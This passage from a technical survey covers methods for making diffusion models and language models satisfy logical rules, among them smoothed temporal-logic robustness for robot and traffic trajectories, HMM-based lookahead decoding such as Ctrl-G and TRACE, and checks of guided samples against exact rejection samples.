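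For example, the first four "clear" margins are 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Negating them gives −0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and with γ = 0.4, θ is −0.25. The violating sample, at −0.1, gets a weight of (0.1 + 0.25)/0.4 = 0.875, the sample at 0.2 gets 0.125, and the other two get zero weight. The smooth minimum is −0.106, slightly below the exact minimum of −0.1.

The error of a single minimum or maximum is at most γ/2 for any number of samples. Errors add up in a nested formula, and "until" contributes two errors because it takes minima inside a maximum. If k violating samples lie at least Δ below the rest, their combined share of the gradient is at least the smaller of 1 and kΔ/γ. In the example with 10 violating samples, the same worst-case error allows γ ≈ 2ε, so they get the entire gradient at every N.

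### The manipulator test

Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm with a task like the one above. In four starting trajectories, the gripper strayed into the person's area for about 0.3 seconds and then waited at the pick-up point. They lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds by extending the wait. The exact robustness was −0.050, with each margin divided by its threshold. The log-sum-exp and sparsemax measures had the same worst-case error for each minimum or maximum.

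| Smooth measure | Value at 10 s | Gradient weight on violating samples, 10 s | Same, 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Generalised mean | −0.029 | 0.588 | 0.467 |
| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Plain log-sum-exp accepted the violating trajectory. The sound version of log-sum-exp rejected it, but the gradient weight on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04. The generalised mean, an average that always has the same sign as the exact robustness, kept more of its weight on those samples.

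The weights affected how quickly a solver repaired the trajectories. For 40-second tasks with an initial robustness of −0.05, the median run first satisfied the rule after one update with sparsemax and after 17 with the sound log-sum-exp. In a separate test with a wheeled robot, a solver that used plain log-sum-exp produced a path that met all its smoothed constraints but cut 5.8 cm into a forbidden area.

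Sparsemax is more pessimistic than the sound log-sum-exp when many samples tie, so it can reject a trajectory that satisfies the rule by a small margin. At 40 seconds, 3 of 32 runs never met the sparsemax constraint. A sample beyond the threshold also does not affect the gradient, even if it is about to become the worst.

All these tests used trajectory optimisation, in which a solver adjusts a robot's control inputs directly. Damera and colleagues did not test sparsemax in a diffusion sampler, where its advantage may differ in size because the learned score and the added noise also move the samples.

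Even a well-distributed gradient can lead to a poor local optimum. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) note in *STL-SVPIO* that gradient methods for temporal logic often get stuck in local optima. They optimise a population of control sequences that repel one another, so that the sequences explore different solutions. A diffusion sampler gets some of the same variety from its random starting noise.

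### Traffic that follows rules

*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) was an early application to diffusion models. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves realistically and follows instructions, such as a speed limit or a route through a given point. The generator learned from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in two cities. It generates accelerations and turning rates, and a simple vehicle model converts them into positions, so the cars can't move in physically impossible ways.

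At each of 100 denoising steps, the sampler does the following:

1. The network predicts the mean of the next, slightly less noisy trajectory.
2. The sampler shifts this mean along the gradient of the robustness. A cap, equal to the noise variance of that step, limits the shift.
3. The sampler adds fresh noise and continues.

The procedure evaluates the rule on the still-noisy trajectory rather than on the clean estimate. It generates several trajectories at once and keeps the one that best satisfies the rule. For rules such as "no collisions", it steers all the cars in a scene together.

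Zhong and colleagues wrote the speed limit as an "always" rule and the waypoint as an "eventually" rule. The stop-sign rule nests these operators to require that whenever a car is in the stop region, it eventually stands still there for a set time. The table compares unguided and guided traffic in 100 test scenes of 20 seconds each. Lower values are better throughout, and the violation measure differs by rule.

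| Rule | Violation | Deviation from real driving | Cars that crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30.1% → 16.5% |
| Target speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30.1% → 17.9% |
| No collision | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30.1% → 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30.1% → 45.5% |
| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30.1% → 38.7% |

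Enforcing the speed limit gave the best results on all three measures, perhaps because slower cars also crash less. The rule about staying on the road hardly reduced violations, and the failure rate rose by half.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the components separately for the speed limit. Choosing the best of several unguided trajectories reduced the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, whereas guidance without this selection reduced it to 0.039. Without the vehicle model, guided traffic deviated from real driving by 3.42 instead of 0.36, and 61% of cars crashed or left the road.

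### Dangerous scenes and spatial rules

Testing a self-driving car also requires dangerous situations, which are rare in recorded traffic. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra et al., 2026) presents STRELGen, which searches a traffic generator for such scenes. It uses a logic with spatial as well as temporal operators, because "some car comes close to some pedestrian" would otherwise need a separate clause for every pair.

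At each moment, the logic treats the scene as a network. The road users are its nodes, and a link means that two of them interact, for example because one can see the other. A distance function measures how far apart they are. There are two basic spatial operators:

- "A reach B" holds at a node if a path of permitted length leads from it to a node where B holds, and A holds at every node before that.
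- "Escape A" holds at a node if a path on which A always holds leads to a node at a permitted distance from the start.

Three more operators can be derived from these. "Somewhere" and "everywhere" apply to the nodes within a given distance, and "A surround B" describes a group of A nodes enclosed by B nodes.

A category such as "is a pedestrian" is difficult to handle because it is either true or false and has no margin. Bonin and colleagues therefore gave each type of road user a colour and attached the permitted colours to each atom. The atom "moving pedestrian" uses speed as its margin for pedestrians and is minus infinity for other road users. The robustness of the complete formula then varies smoothly with the motion of the relevant road users.

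STRELGen optimises the sampler's starting noise z by gradient ascent. The objective is the one given earlier for this method, with the robustness of the finished scene G(z) in place of c and an adjustable weight λ on the likelihood penalty:

ρ(G(z)) − (λ/2)‖z‖²

The likelihood penalty does not fully ensure plausibility, because the most likely single point is z = 0, while a typical draw with d coordinates has length about √d. Bonin and colleagues also wrote formulas for realistic motion, but found that the penalty alone gave plausible trajectories.

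The STRELGen experiments tested three formulas: a fast vehicle comes close to a cyclist or pedestrian, a fast vehicle has a slow one just ahead, and slow cars surround a fast car. About 13.6% of unguided scenes satisfied their formula, compared with 100% of STRELGen's. The number of scenes out of 30 in which a vehicle came within 0.9 m of another road user also rose, from 0 to 5 for the first formula, from 5 to 19 for the second, and from 0 to 7 for the third.

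The 100% figure partly reflects the algorithm's stopping rule. If a search ends without positive robustness, STRELGen draws new noise and starts again, so it returns only scenes that satisfy the formula. The number of restarts would be a better measure of how well the search works. The tests also covered only three traffic situations, with one formula for each and 30 generated scenes per formula. Bonin and colleagues chose the situations from those with the most road users or the most types of road user, which may have made dangerous encounters easier to create.

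Rejection sampling would be a strong alternative here, since at an acceptance rate of 13.6% it needs only about seven draws per scene. The search is more useful for formulas that unguided samples almost never satisfy.

### Robot policies that generate only actions

A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that generates a robot's next few actions. Many such policies don't predict where the actions will lead, so their output can't be checked against a rule about positions or angles. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, June 2026) solves this by training a separate network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Applying this model repeatedly turns a proposed action sequence into a predicted trajectory.

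The sampler computes the robustness of this trajectory and passes the gradient of that robustness back through the world model to the actions. It adds the gradient at each denoising step, then makes a few further adjustments to the finished actions. The policy needs no retraining, and a user can supply a new rule while the robot is operating.

In the only task tested, a simulated robot picked up a can and dropped it into a box. The rule required the can to stay within 5° of upright throughout. Over 50 runs, the unguided policy violated the rule in 84% of cases. Choosing the best of several sampled action sequences reduced this only to 82%, while guidance reduced it to 4%. The average tilt fell from 8.5° to 1.9°, and the robot completed the task every time. The small gain from selection suggests that the policy rarely produced suitable actions by itself and that the gradient had to change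 them.

The margin in this experiment was the cosine of the tilt angle minus cos 5°, so even a perfectly upright can has a margin of only 0.004. If an AND combined this atom with a distance in metres, the tilt would usually determine the minimum whenever the robot had more than a few millimetres of clearance, so rescaling the margins would become essential.

Atoms that can only be true or false pose a harder problem. If "the light is on" has margin +1 or −1, then "eventually the light is on" scores −1 for every failed attempt. A robot that barely misses the switch gets the same score as one that moves away from it, and the gradient is zero. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, an August 2026 follow-up by Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, therefore stops using robustness for such goals.

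A trained network predicts which yes-or-no fact a proposed movement will change next. An automaton, a diagram of the stages in which a robot can complete the formula, tracks what the robot has already done. The robot samples several movements and carries out the one with the best predicted progress through the automaton. Robustness remains an optional final adjustment for rules with useful margins, such as avoiding a region.

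### Plans for many robots

When many robots share a space, each must follow its own rule without hitting the others. Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model on trajectories of single robots and used it to generate plans for a whole group. Only the guidance accounts for interactions between robots. One guidance term is the robustness of each robot's rule, and the other penalises the gap between the plan and the path that the robots' collision-avoiding controller would take. The second term requires simulating the group, so the sampler computes it only in the final part of the run, such as the last 20% of steps.

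The sampler rescales each robot's gradient to a standard length so that a small gradient doesn't weaken the guidance. This doesn't change how the gradient is distributed over time. If a rule's gradient is spread over harmless moments, the sampler would still correct the violation slowly.

Guidance alone was not reliable enough. Eappen and colleagues cite success rates of 50% to 80% for related methods with a single robot. Their planner therefore checks the exact robustness of every robot's plan, keeps the plans that pass, and resamples the rest up to 40 times, with eight candidates for the group each time.

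In simulations with 32 robots, at least 84% of runs succeeded, meaning that the robots satisfied their rules without colliding. Most failures were collisions, not rule violations. The routes were about 48% longer than those of a planner that handled each robot separately, but that planner's average success rate was 64%. In a larger test area, the share of robots that stayed safe fell from 95% with 32 robots to 42% with 128.

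Deadlines are weaker in Eappen and colleagues' system because each robot moves through its plan at its own pace. "Within ten steps" refers to steps of the plan, not seconds, so a robot that waits for others can satisfy the formula and still arrive late. With 32 robots, the average robot took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as a robot working alone.

Success rates from different systems are hard to compare because the number of attempts varies widely. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator trained to take the formula as an input, so it needs no guidance. The paper reports 67.45% success on a robot-arm task, but counts a task as solved if any of 1,024 generated trajectories satisfies the formula. A robot that can execute only one trajectory also needs a reliable way to pick one that satisfies the formula.

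### What a positive robustness value leaves open

A trajectory can satisfy a rule at every sample and violate it in between. *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL* (2020) identifies this problem in exact planners that use sampled time, and the guarantees for sparsemax don't cover violations between samples either. For an "always" rule, requiring a larger margin at each sample can prevent these violations. If the margin changes by at most L per second and samples are h seconds apart, it can fall at most Lh/2 below the lower of two neighbouring samples. Two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s, sampled every 0.1 seconds, therefore need a margin of more than 0.75 m at each sample. An "eventually" rule needs no such correction if meeting the condition at one sampled moment is enough.

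Errors in the world model can also make a positive value misleading. Minima and maxima don't amplify errors, so if every predicted margin is accurate to within 5 cm, a predicted robustness above 5 cm is enough to ensure that the rule holds in execution. But prediction errors tend to accumulate over longer sequences. Guidance may also favour actions for which the model is too optimistic, much as image guidance can exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Measuring the margins during execution, as in the 50 runs with the can, is a better test than the predicted robustness.

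Robustness measures only how well a trajectory satisfies the written rules. For example, a car that stands still in the middle of a junction still obeys a speed limit. The generator's training discourages such behaviour, but guidance can override that training. In the traffic experiments, the waypoint formula included no rule against crashing or leaving the road. Cars steered with it got much closer to the waypoint, but the share that crashed or left the road rose from 30% to 39%.

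## Enforcing logical constraints on generated text

A sampler can shift a robot's path by a millimetre and measure whether the path's robustness improved, but it can't make such small changes to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between "dry" and "sweet". A penalty can assign a value to every text, but it has no gradient with respect to the tokens.

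Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time, without revising earlier tokens. This makes a rule such as "the last word is 'sweet'" hard to enforce, because a program can check it only once the text is finished, but every word from the first has to lead towards that ending. Early methods replaced the tokens with continuous vectors so that they could use gradients to revise the whole text at once. Most newer methods keep the tokens and estimate, at each step, how likely the finished text is to satisfy the rule.

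### Gradient search over relaxed tokens

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives each position in the text one number for every token in the vocabulary. Converting these numbers to probabilities produces a blend of tokens, such as 70% "dry" and 30% "sweet". The language model can take a blend as input in the form of a weighted average of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. This makes it possible to differentiate a penalty that combines fluency with terms for the task, such as overlap with required keywords. About 2,000 Langevin steps, which are gradient steps with added noise, then adjust all positions together.

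At the end, COLD has to convert the blends back into tokens. Picking the highest-scoring token at each position can give clumsy text, so COLD takes the language model's k most likely tokens and picks the one that scores highest in the blend. This discards any token outside the k most likely, even if the search settled on it.

The effect appeared when COLD wrote a sentence to link a given beginning and ending. With k = 2, human raters scored grammar at 4.38 out of 5 and coherence with the ending at 2.88. With k = 10, grammar fell to 4.09 and coherence rose to 3.09, because the looser rounding kept more of the fit to the ending. In a keyword task, COLD included 94.5% of the required words, compared with 91.0% for a specialised search method, but raters found its sentences less fluent (2.07 against 2.53 out of 3).

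*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which moves the rounding into the sampling loop. MuCoLa stores one embedding per position and moves it to the nearest real token's embedding after every Langevin step. Without this projection, most results with low penalties were garbled. Each constraint is a threshold, such as "toxicity below 0.01", with a multiplier that adapts to violations during the run, as in the primal-dual methods for diffusion models.

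On a standard toxicity test with 25 continuations per prompt, MuCoLa cut the probability of generating at least one toxic continuation from 0.520 to 0.088. It took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, and the user had to set the text length in advance.

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa samples from the distribution it aims for. COLD samples blends of tokens, and the total probability of the blends that round to a token can differ greatly from the probability of the token itself. MuCoLa computes gradients only at real tokens, and those gradients don't determine how probable the tokens are.

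For example, suppose two tokens lie at −1 and 1 on a line and the log-density is (3x − x³)/2. Its slope is zero at both tokens, but its values there are −1 and 1, so the second token should appear e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the first. A flat log-density also has zero slope at both tokens, but it makes them equally likely. MuCoLa visits both tokens equally often in either case because the slopes are the same.

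*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) had already pointed out that the projection makes MuCoLa an invalid sampler. Du and colleagues found that this paper's alternative relies on an unrealistic assumption about how the embeddings divide the space. They instead proposed moves between real tokens and accepted or rejected each move according to the actual probabilities. In their experiments, correct samplers generally produced more fluent text and followed the constraints better.

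### Lookahead probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of each next token under a formula φ:

P(token | prefix, φ) ∝ P(token | prefix) · P(φ | prefix, token)

The first factor is the language model's usual output. The second is the lookahead probability, the chance that the finished text will satisfy φ if the model adds this token and then continues as usual.

Suppose a model describes wines in two words. The first is "light" or "rich", and the second is "dry" or "sweet". A rule requires the text to end in "sweet".

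| First word | Model's probability | Chance that "sweet" follows | Product | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20% |
| rich | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 80% |

The products add up to 0.2, which is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling would produce the same shares. So the model should start with "rich" four times out of five, although it normally prefers "light".

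A soft rule works the same way, with the average weight E[e^c] in place of the probability. If texts ending in "dry" keep a tenth of their weight, the averages are 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 after "light" and 0.82 after "rich". The shares of "light" and "rich" become 41% and 59%, and about 71% of texts end in "sweet". The same average defines exact guidance in a diffusion model, but no gradient is necessary here because the sampler can compare all the candidate tokens directly.

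The lookahead probability, which is the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint given the prefix, is hard to compute because there are so many possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 30 positions left, there are about 10^141. Some earlier methods trained a network to predict this probability from the prefix, but they required new training data for each kind of constraint and could not guarantee that the text would satisfy it. One of them, FUDGE, included all the required concepts in only 47% of sentences on a keyword benchmark.

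### Ctrl-G

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which replaces the language model with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model (HMM), for the lookahead only. At each position, an HMM samples a hidden state that depends only on the previous state, then emits a token that depends only on the new state. An HMM generates poor text, but it allows exact sums over all continuations. Ctrl-G trains the HMM once on text sampled from the language model and reuses it for every formula.

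The formula becomes a finite automaton that reads the text and tracks progress toward satisfying the formula. For "the text contains 'gets cold'", three states are enough: no progress toward the phrase, "gets" was the last word, and the phrase has appeared. A text satisfies the formula if the automaton finishes in the third state.

Let L_t(z, s) be the probability of finishing in an accepting state when the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. Then

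L_t(z, s) = ∑_z′ P(z′ | z) ∑_x P(x | z′) · L_{t+1}(z′, s′)

where s′ is the automaton's state after it reads token x. At the end of the text, L is 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. The program works backwards from there, once per formula. During generation, it averages L over the hidden states that the prefix makes likely. For n tokens, h hidden states and an automaton with m edges, the computation takes a number of operations proportional to n·m·h². Replacing the final zeros with small weights would turn the hard formula into a soft one.

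In the wine example, suppose the HMM has two hidden states, and "sweet" follows with probability 0.05 from the first and 0.55 from the second. After "light", the HMM is in the first state with probability 0.9, so the lookahead is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10. After "rich", it is in the second state with probability 0.9, so the lookahead is 0.50. Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and normalizing gives shares of 44% and 56%, compared with the correct 20% and 80%. Every text still ends in "sweet", because the lookahead for a finished text is exactly 1 or 0. Errors in the HMM therefore change how often each text is generated, but every text still satisfies the formula. The shares depend only on the ratio between the lookaheads, so they would still be correct if the HMM underestimated both by the same factor.

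Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence containing three to five given concepts. Ctrl-G included all the concepts every time, and on most measures its sentences resembled human-written ones more closely than those of earlier methods did. In a story-editing test, they combined a language model of 7 billion parameters with an HMM of 2 billion to write insertions with given phrases, a given length or both. Ctrl-G always satisfied the constraints, and in 79% of cases raters also scored the text above 3 out of 5. GPT-4 met both criteria in 24% of cases. When the task was to continue a story rather than fill a gap, GPT-4 wrote better text than Ctrl-G but satisfied the constraints only 57% of the time.

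Later work has reused the HMM. *Norm-Q* (2025) compresses it to save memory, since even a version with 4,096 hidden states has 223 million parameters. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses the HMM to steer a model's reasoning toward chosen patterns during reinforcement learning.

### Learned attributes with TRACE

An automaton can't recognise toxicity or a writing style. For such attributes, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, kept the HMM and replaced the automaton with a small classifier. (Their system, TRACE, is unrelated to the style-transfer method of the same name.) The classifier gives every token a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

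P(attribute | text) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

The logarithm of this product is a sum of penalties, one per token, so the backward recurrence still works. However, a token has the same weight in every context, so "stupid" is penalized as much in "not stupid" as in an insult. Weng and colleagues confirmed that neural classifiers judge toxicity more accurately than this product. Even so, exact lookahead with the simple classifier reduced toxicity more than older methods that used better classifiers with poorer lookahead.

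With GPT-2 Large, TRACE reduced the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 0.254 to 0.026, and generation took about 10% longer. The comparison with MuCoLa's 0.088 is unreliable, because the unsteered model scored 0.520 rather than 0.254 in the MuCoLa experiments, and Weng and colleagues took most older results from earlier papers. They themselves ran one strong competitor, DPO, which retrains the language model on preferred and rejected texts. DPO also reached 0.026, but its texts were less varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.76, compared with 0.87 for both TRACE and the unsteered model.

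Fitting the classifier for a new attribute takes about ten seconds or less. In one test, TRACE imitated 76 fictional and historical characters after about three seconds of training for each. A multiplier on the log-odds of the lookahead controls how strictly the constraint is enforced, and raising it from 1 to 1.8 made the text less toxic but also less fluent. To combine two attributes with AND, TRACE multiplies their token weights. This is similar to adding penalties in log-probabilistic logic, and it also assumes independence.

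### How blocking illegal tokens distorts the distribution

Many systems for generating structured output block any token that would make the formula impossible to satisfy and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This amounts to setting every non-zero lookahead probability to 1.

In the wine example, both first words are allowed because "sweet" can follow either. The model starts with "light" 80% of the time, and the block on "dry" then forces "sweet". The output is 80% "light sweet" and 20% "rich sweet", the reverse of the correct shares. Every text satisfies the rule, but most are phrases to which the model assigns low probability.

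Zhang and colleagues show how blocking illegal tokens distorts longer text. When they required a sentence to end with "in the park", a blocking system attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". The distortion depends on how much the lookahead varies between legal tokens, and it is small if the model would nearly always have followed the format anyway.

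Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the share of texts that start with each word by running many texts in parallel. Suppose 1,000 texts use blocking, and 800 start with "light" and 200 with "rich". At the second word, blocking leaves 5% of the model's probability in the first group and 80% in the second. Weighting each text by these values gives the groups totals of 40 and 160, and resampling restores the correct shares of 20% and 80%. The effective sample size is about 308. Starting from the HMM's approximate lookahead would raise it to about 805 because the weights would be more even.

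With only four texts, there is a 41% chance that all of them start with "light", and resampling then cannot produce "rich". One can also finish every text first, multiply the shares left after blocking at each step, and pick a text with probability proportional to its product. This makes the same correction but uses more computation on texts that are unlikely to be selected.

In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) describe impressive results from a 2025 sequential Monte Carlo method for code and data formats, but they expect it to need many texts generated in parallel because it lacks an exact lookahead.

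### Nested formats

Code and data formats often contain brackets inside brackets. A finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting, and even with a depth limit it may need a separate state for every possible combination of open brackets. With two bracket types, the number of combinations doubles with each level of nesting. Prompting is not a reliable substitute. When Scribner and colleagues asked four large open models for short sequences of correctly nested brackets, all four did worse with less familiar bracket pairs.

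The PASTA-G method uses a pushdown automaton, which keeps a stack of unclosed items. To find the probability that every item closes by the end of the text, it looks at each number of tokens that closing the top item could take and multiplies the probability of that number by the probability that the rest close in the remaining tokens. Storing these results avoids listing every possible stack.

In tests with two-state HMMs and sequences of up to ten tokens, PASTA-G gave exactly the same results as full enumeration. Its running time grew quadratically with sequence length, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially. The timing comparison used a single bracket type. A simple depth counter would have kept Ctrl-G's automaton small for this language, so the comparison overstates the gap.

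Scribner and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a large language model, whose tokens often combine or split the symbols of a grammar. Memory could be another obstacle, since the stored table grows with the square of the number of hidden states. The table would have more than 100 billion entries with the 32,768 states of the larger Ctrl-G models and a limit of 100 tokens.

### Automata-guided search

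Some applications need one good text rather than a representative sample. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising prefixes and extends them all at each step. Its formulas use "until" and "eventually" as in signal temporal logic, but the atoms are words and have no margins.

TRIDENT computes the smallest number of tokens that would take the automaton from each state to an accepting one. It discards any prefix that can no longer finish in time, and raises the scores of tokens that make progress. The strength of this push is

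α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d/r)^γ)

where d is the number of tokens still required and r is the number left. With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, a prefix that needs 5 tokens and has 20 left gets α = 0.625. With 5 left, α reaches 1.

On CommonGen, TRIDENT also included every concept. Its sentences scored higher than Ctrl-G's on two measures of similarity to human-written ones and slightly lower on two others. With 64 beams, it took about 55% as long as Ctrl-G. But TRIDENT searches for likely texts instead of sampling. In the wine example, a search for the most likely permitted text returns "rich sweet" every time.

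Collura and colleagues also required the concepts to appear in a given order. GPT-4 did this in 83.3% of cases, o1, an early reasoning model, in 99.8%, and TRIDENT, using a model with 8 billion parameters, in 100%. For ordinary keyword rules, the main advantages of enforcing the constraints over prompting a strong model are now that the output is guaranteed to satisfy them and that a small model can be used.

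### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with every position hidden. At each step they predict all the hidden tokens at once, keep some of the predictions and hide the rest again. The predictions within a step are independent, so blocking illegal tokens one position at a time isn't enough. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is legal in either position, but independent choices can produce two full stops.

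Their algorithm samples all positions jointly from the model's predictions, restricted to texts that the automaton accepts. To save time, it first samples the automaton's state in the middle of the text. The two halves are then independent and can be split again in parallel, so a text of 256 tokens needs about 8 rounds of splitting instead of 256 successive steps.

On a function-calling benchmark, the constraint raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always chose the most probable output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled randomly. The constraint added less than 5% to the running time.

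Each step is exact for that step's predictions, but the sequence of steps doesn't sample exactly from the whole model's constrained distribution. In the wine example, the first step predicts "light" with probability 0.8, independently of the second word. If the sampler keeps the first word from that step, 80% of texts begin with "light", as with blocking. If it keeps "sweet" first, the next prediction is conditioned on that word and gives "rich" its correct 80%. Dang and Ermon decide which tokens to keep by their probability under the constraint. Here that rule favours "sweet", which has probability 1, so the result is correct.

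### Soft and hard methods, and what they can express

| Method | Treatment of the rule | Distribution of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| COLD, MuCoLa | Soft, including soft versions of keyword rules | Approximate, with errors from rounding or projection |
| TRACE | Soft | Approximate, limited by the HMM |
| Blocking illegal tokens | Hard | Can be badly distorted |
| Blocking with sequential Monte Carlo | Hard | Approaches the correct one as the number of texts grows |
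| Ctrl-G, PASTA-G | Hard | Approximate, limited by the HMM |
| TRIDENT | Hard | None; it searches for one likely text |
| Dang and Ermon's algorithm | Hard | Exact within each step, approximate overall |

Automata can express constraints on keywords, forbidden phrases, word counts, order and many formats. They also combine by exact logic, because AND, OR and NOT correspond to the intersection, union and complement of the sets of texts they accept. Repeating a clause therefore leaves the constraint unchanged, whereas repeating a clause in a penalty makes the penalty stricter.

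The amount of computation depends on the number of states. Recording which of five keywords have appeared takes at least 32 states, and adding a word count from 0 to 32 raises that to 1,056. If the keywords must appear in a fixed order, 6 states can replace the 32.

None of these rules covers meaning. An automaton can require an answer to contain a date and a source, but it can't ensure that the date is right or that the source supports the answer. Zhang and colleagues encountered this limit on 293 school mathematics problems where their model had failed to use all the given numbers. Forcing the numbers into the solution raised accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%.

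A soft rule about truth or meaning needs a trained judge to supply the atom, and the language model's own token probabilities are a poor substitute. In an example from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the next word after "A computer is not an". The completed sentence is true, but the probability is spread over many other sensible endings. Correcting for the number of plausible alternatives raised the score to only 0.58.

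## Checking satisfaction and distribution against exact samples

An automaton can guarantee that every finished text satisfies its formula. A soft penalty gives no such guarantee, so users have to measure how many samples comply and whether those samples follow the right distribution. A full check has five steps:

1. Convert each sample to its final form and evaluate the original hard formula on it.
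2. Draw exact samples by rejection, if the acceptance rate allows it.
3. Compare the distribution of each column, and the correlations between columns, in the guided and exact samples.
4. Repeat the comparison between two independent sets of exact samples. The result is the noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces.
5. Measure the quality and the diversity of the samples separately.

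The penalty is a poor substitute for the hard formula in step 1. At k = 30, a wine with acidity 5, alcohol 11, sugar 2 and citric acid 0.5 satisfies the wine formula but is exactly at three thresholds, so its penalty is about −2.1. A wine with alcohol 10.95 that easily satisfies the other clauses violates the formula but has a better penalty, about −1.7. Converting a sample to its final form can also change whether it satisfies the formula. For example, a generated age of 39.6 rounds to 40 and then satisfies "age ≥ 40".

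### Histogram distance and the noise floor

Scassola and colleagues compare samples one column at a time. They divide the column's range into bins and write xᵢ and yᵢ for the shares of the two samples that fall into bin i. The histogram distance is

D = ½ ∑ᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

D also limits how much the two samples' shares can differ in any group of bins. If D is 0.05 for acidity, the two shares of wines in the lower band differ by at most 5 percentage points, as long as a bin edge falls in the gap between the bands.

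Even two sets of exact samples differ by chance. With n samples in each set and B equally full bins, the distance between them is about √(B/(πn)). For 40 bins, this is 0.05 with 5,000 samples per set and 0.16 with 500. A measured distance of 0.1 would therefore indicate a real difference with 5,000 samples but not with 500. Distances from different experiments are comparable only if the bins and sample sizes match.

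Subtracting the floor from the measured distance would overcorrect, because noise adds little when the true distance is large. On average, the true distance lies between the measured value minus the floor and the measured value itself.

### The wine experiment

The wine formula allows two bands of fixed acidity, requires at least 11% alcohol, and connects residual sugar to citric acid through an implication. Scassola and colleagues generated 5,000 wines with guidance and 5,000 by rejection sampling, which accepted about 1.67% of its draws. The table shows the distance between the two sets for each column.

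| Column | Appears in the formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed acidity | Yes | 0.049 |
| Volatile acidity | No | 0.052 |
| Chlorides | No | 0.077 |
| pH | No | 0.087 |
| Free sulfur dioxide | No | 0.094 |
| Density | No | 0.10 |
| Total sulfur dioxide | No | 0.11 |
| Alcohol | Yes | 0.11 |
| Sulphates | No | 0.12 |
| Citric acid | Yes | 0.13 |
| Residual sugar | Yes | 0.15 |

The median distance was about 0.1, compared with about 0.05 between two sets of exact samples. Guidance therefore produced a real but moderate error in most columns.

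Encouragingly, the distance for fixed acidity is no larger than the typical floor, so the sampler divided the wines between the two acidity bands in nearly the right proportions. Guidance with a scaled gradient does not ensure the right proportions, and the final Langevin steps cannot correct them because they cannot move wines between the bands. The two largest errors are in residual sugar and citric acid, the columns that the implication connects.

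The correlation coefficients differed by 0.07 on average. With 5,000 samples in each set, chance would account for only about 0.016, so guidance also changed how the columns vary together.

### Separating relaxation error from sampler error

About 92% of the exact samples and 86% of the guided samples satisfied the hard formula. Rejection sampling draws from the soft target without error, so its 8% violation rate comes from softening the constraint. Of the guided samples, 14% violate the formula, and the sampler's error accounts for the additional 6 points. With 5,000 wines in each set, random variation in that difference is about one point either way.

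Reducing the 8-point error requires a larger k, while the 6-point error requires smaller or additional steps. Without the exact samples, a user might attribute all 14 points to the sampler.

Satisfaction rates for individual clauses would further narrow down the source of the violations. Citric acid is a likely source in the exact samples because this experiment used k = 50 in the original units, which is only 6 per standard deviation if citric acid's standard deviation is 0.12.

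If guidance is too strong early in a run, the guided samples can also satisfy the formula more often than exact samples do. This higher rate means the guided samples don't follow the soft target, so it isn't a sign of success.

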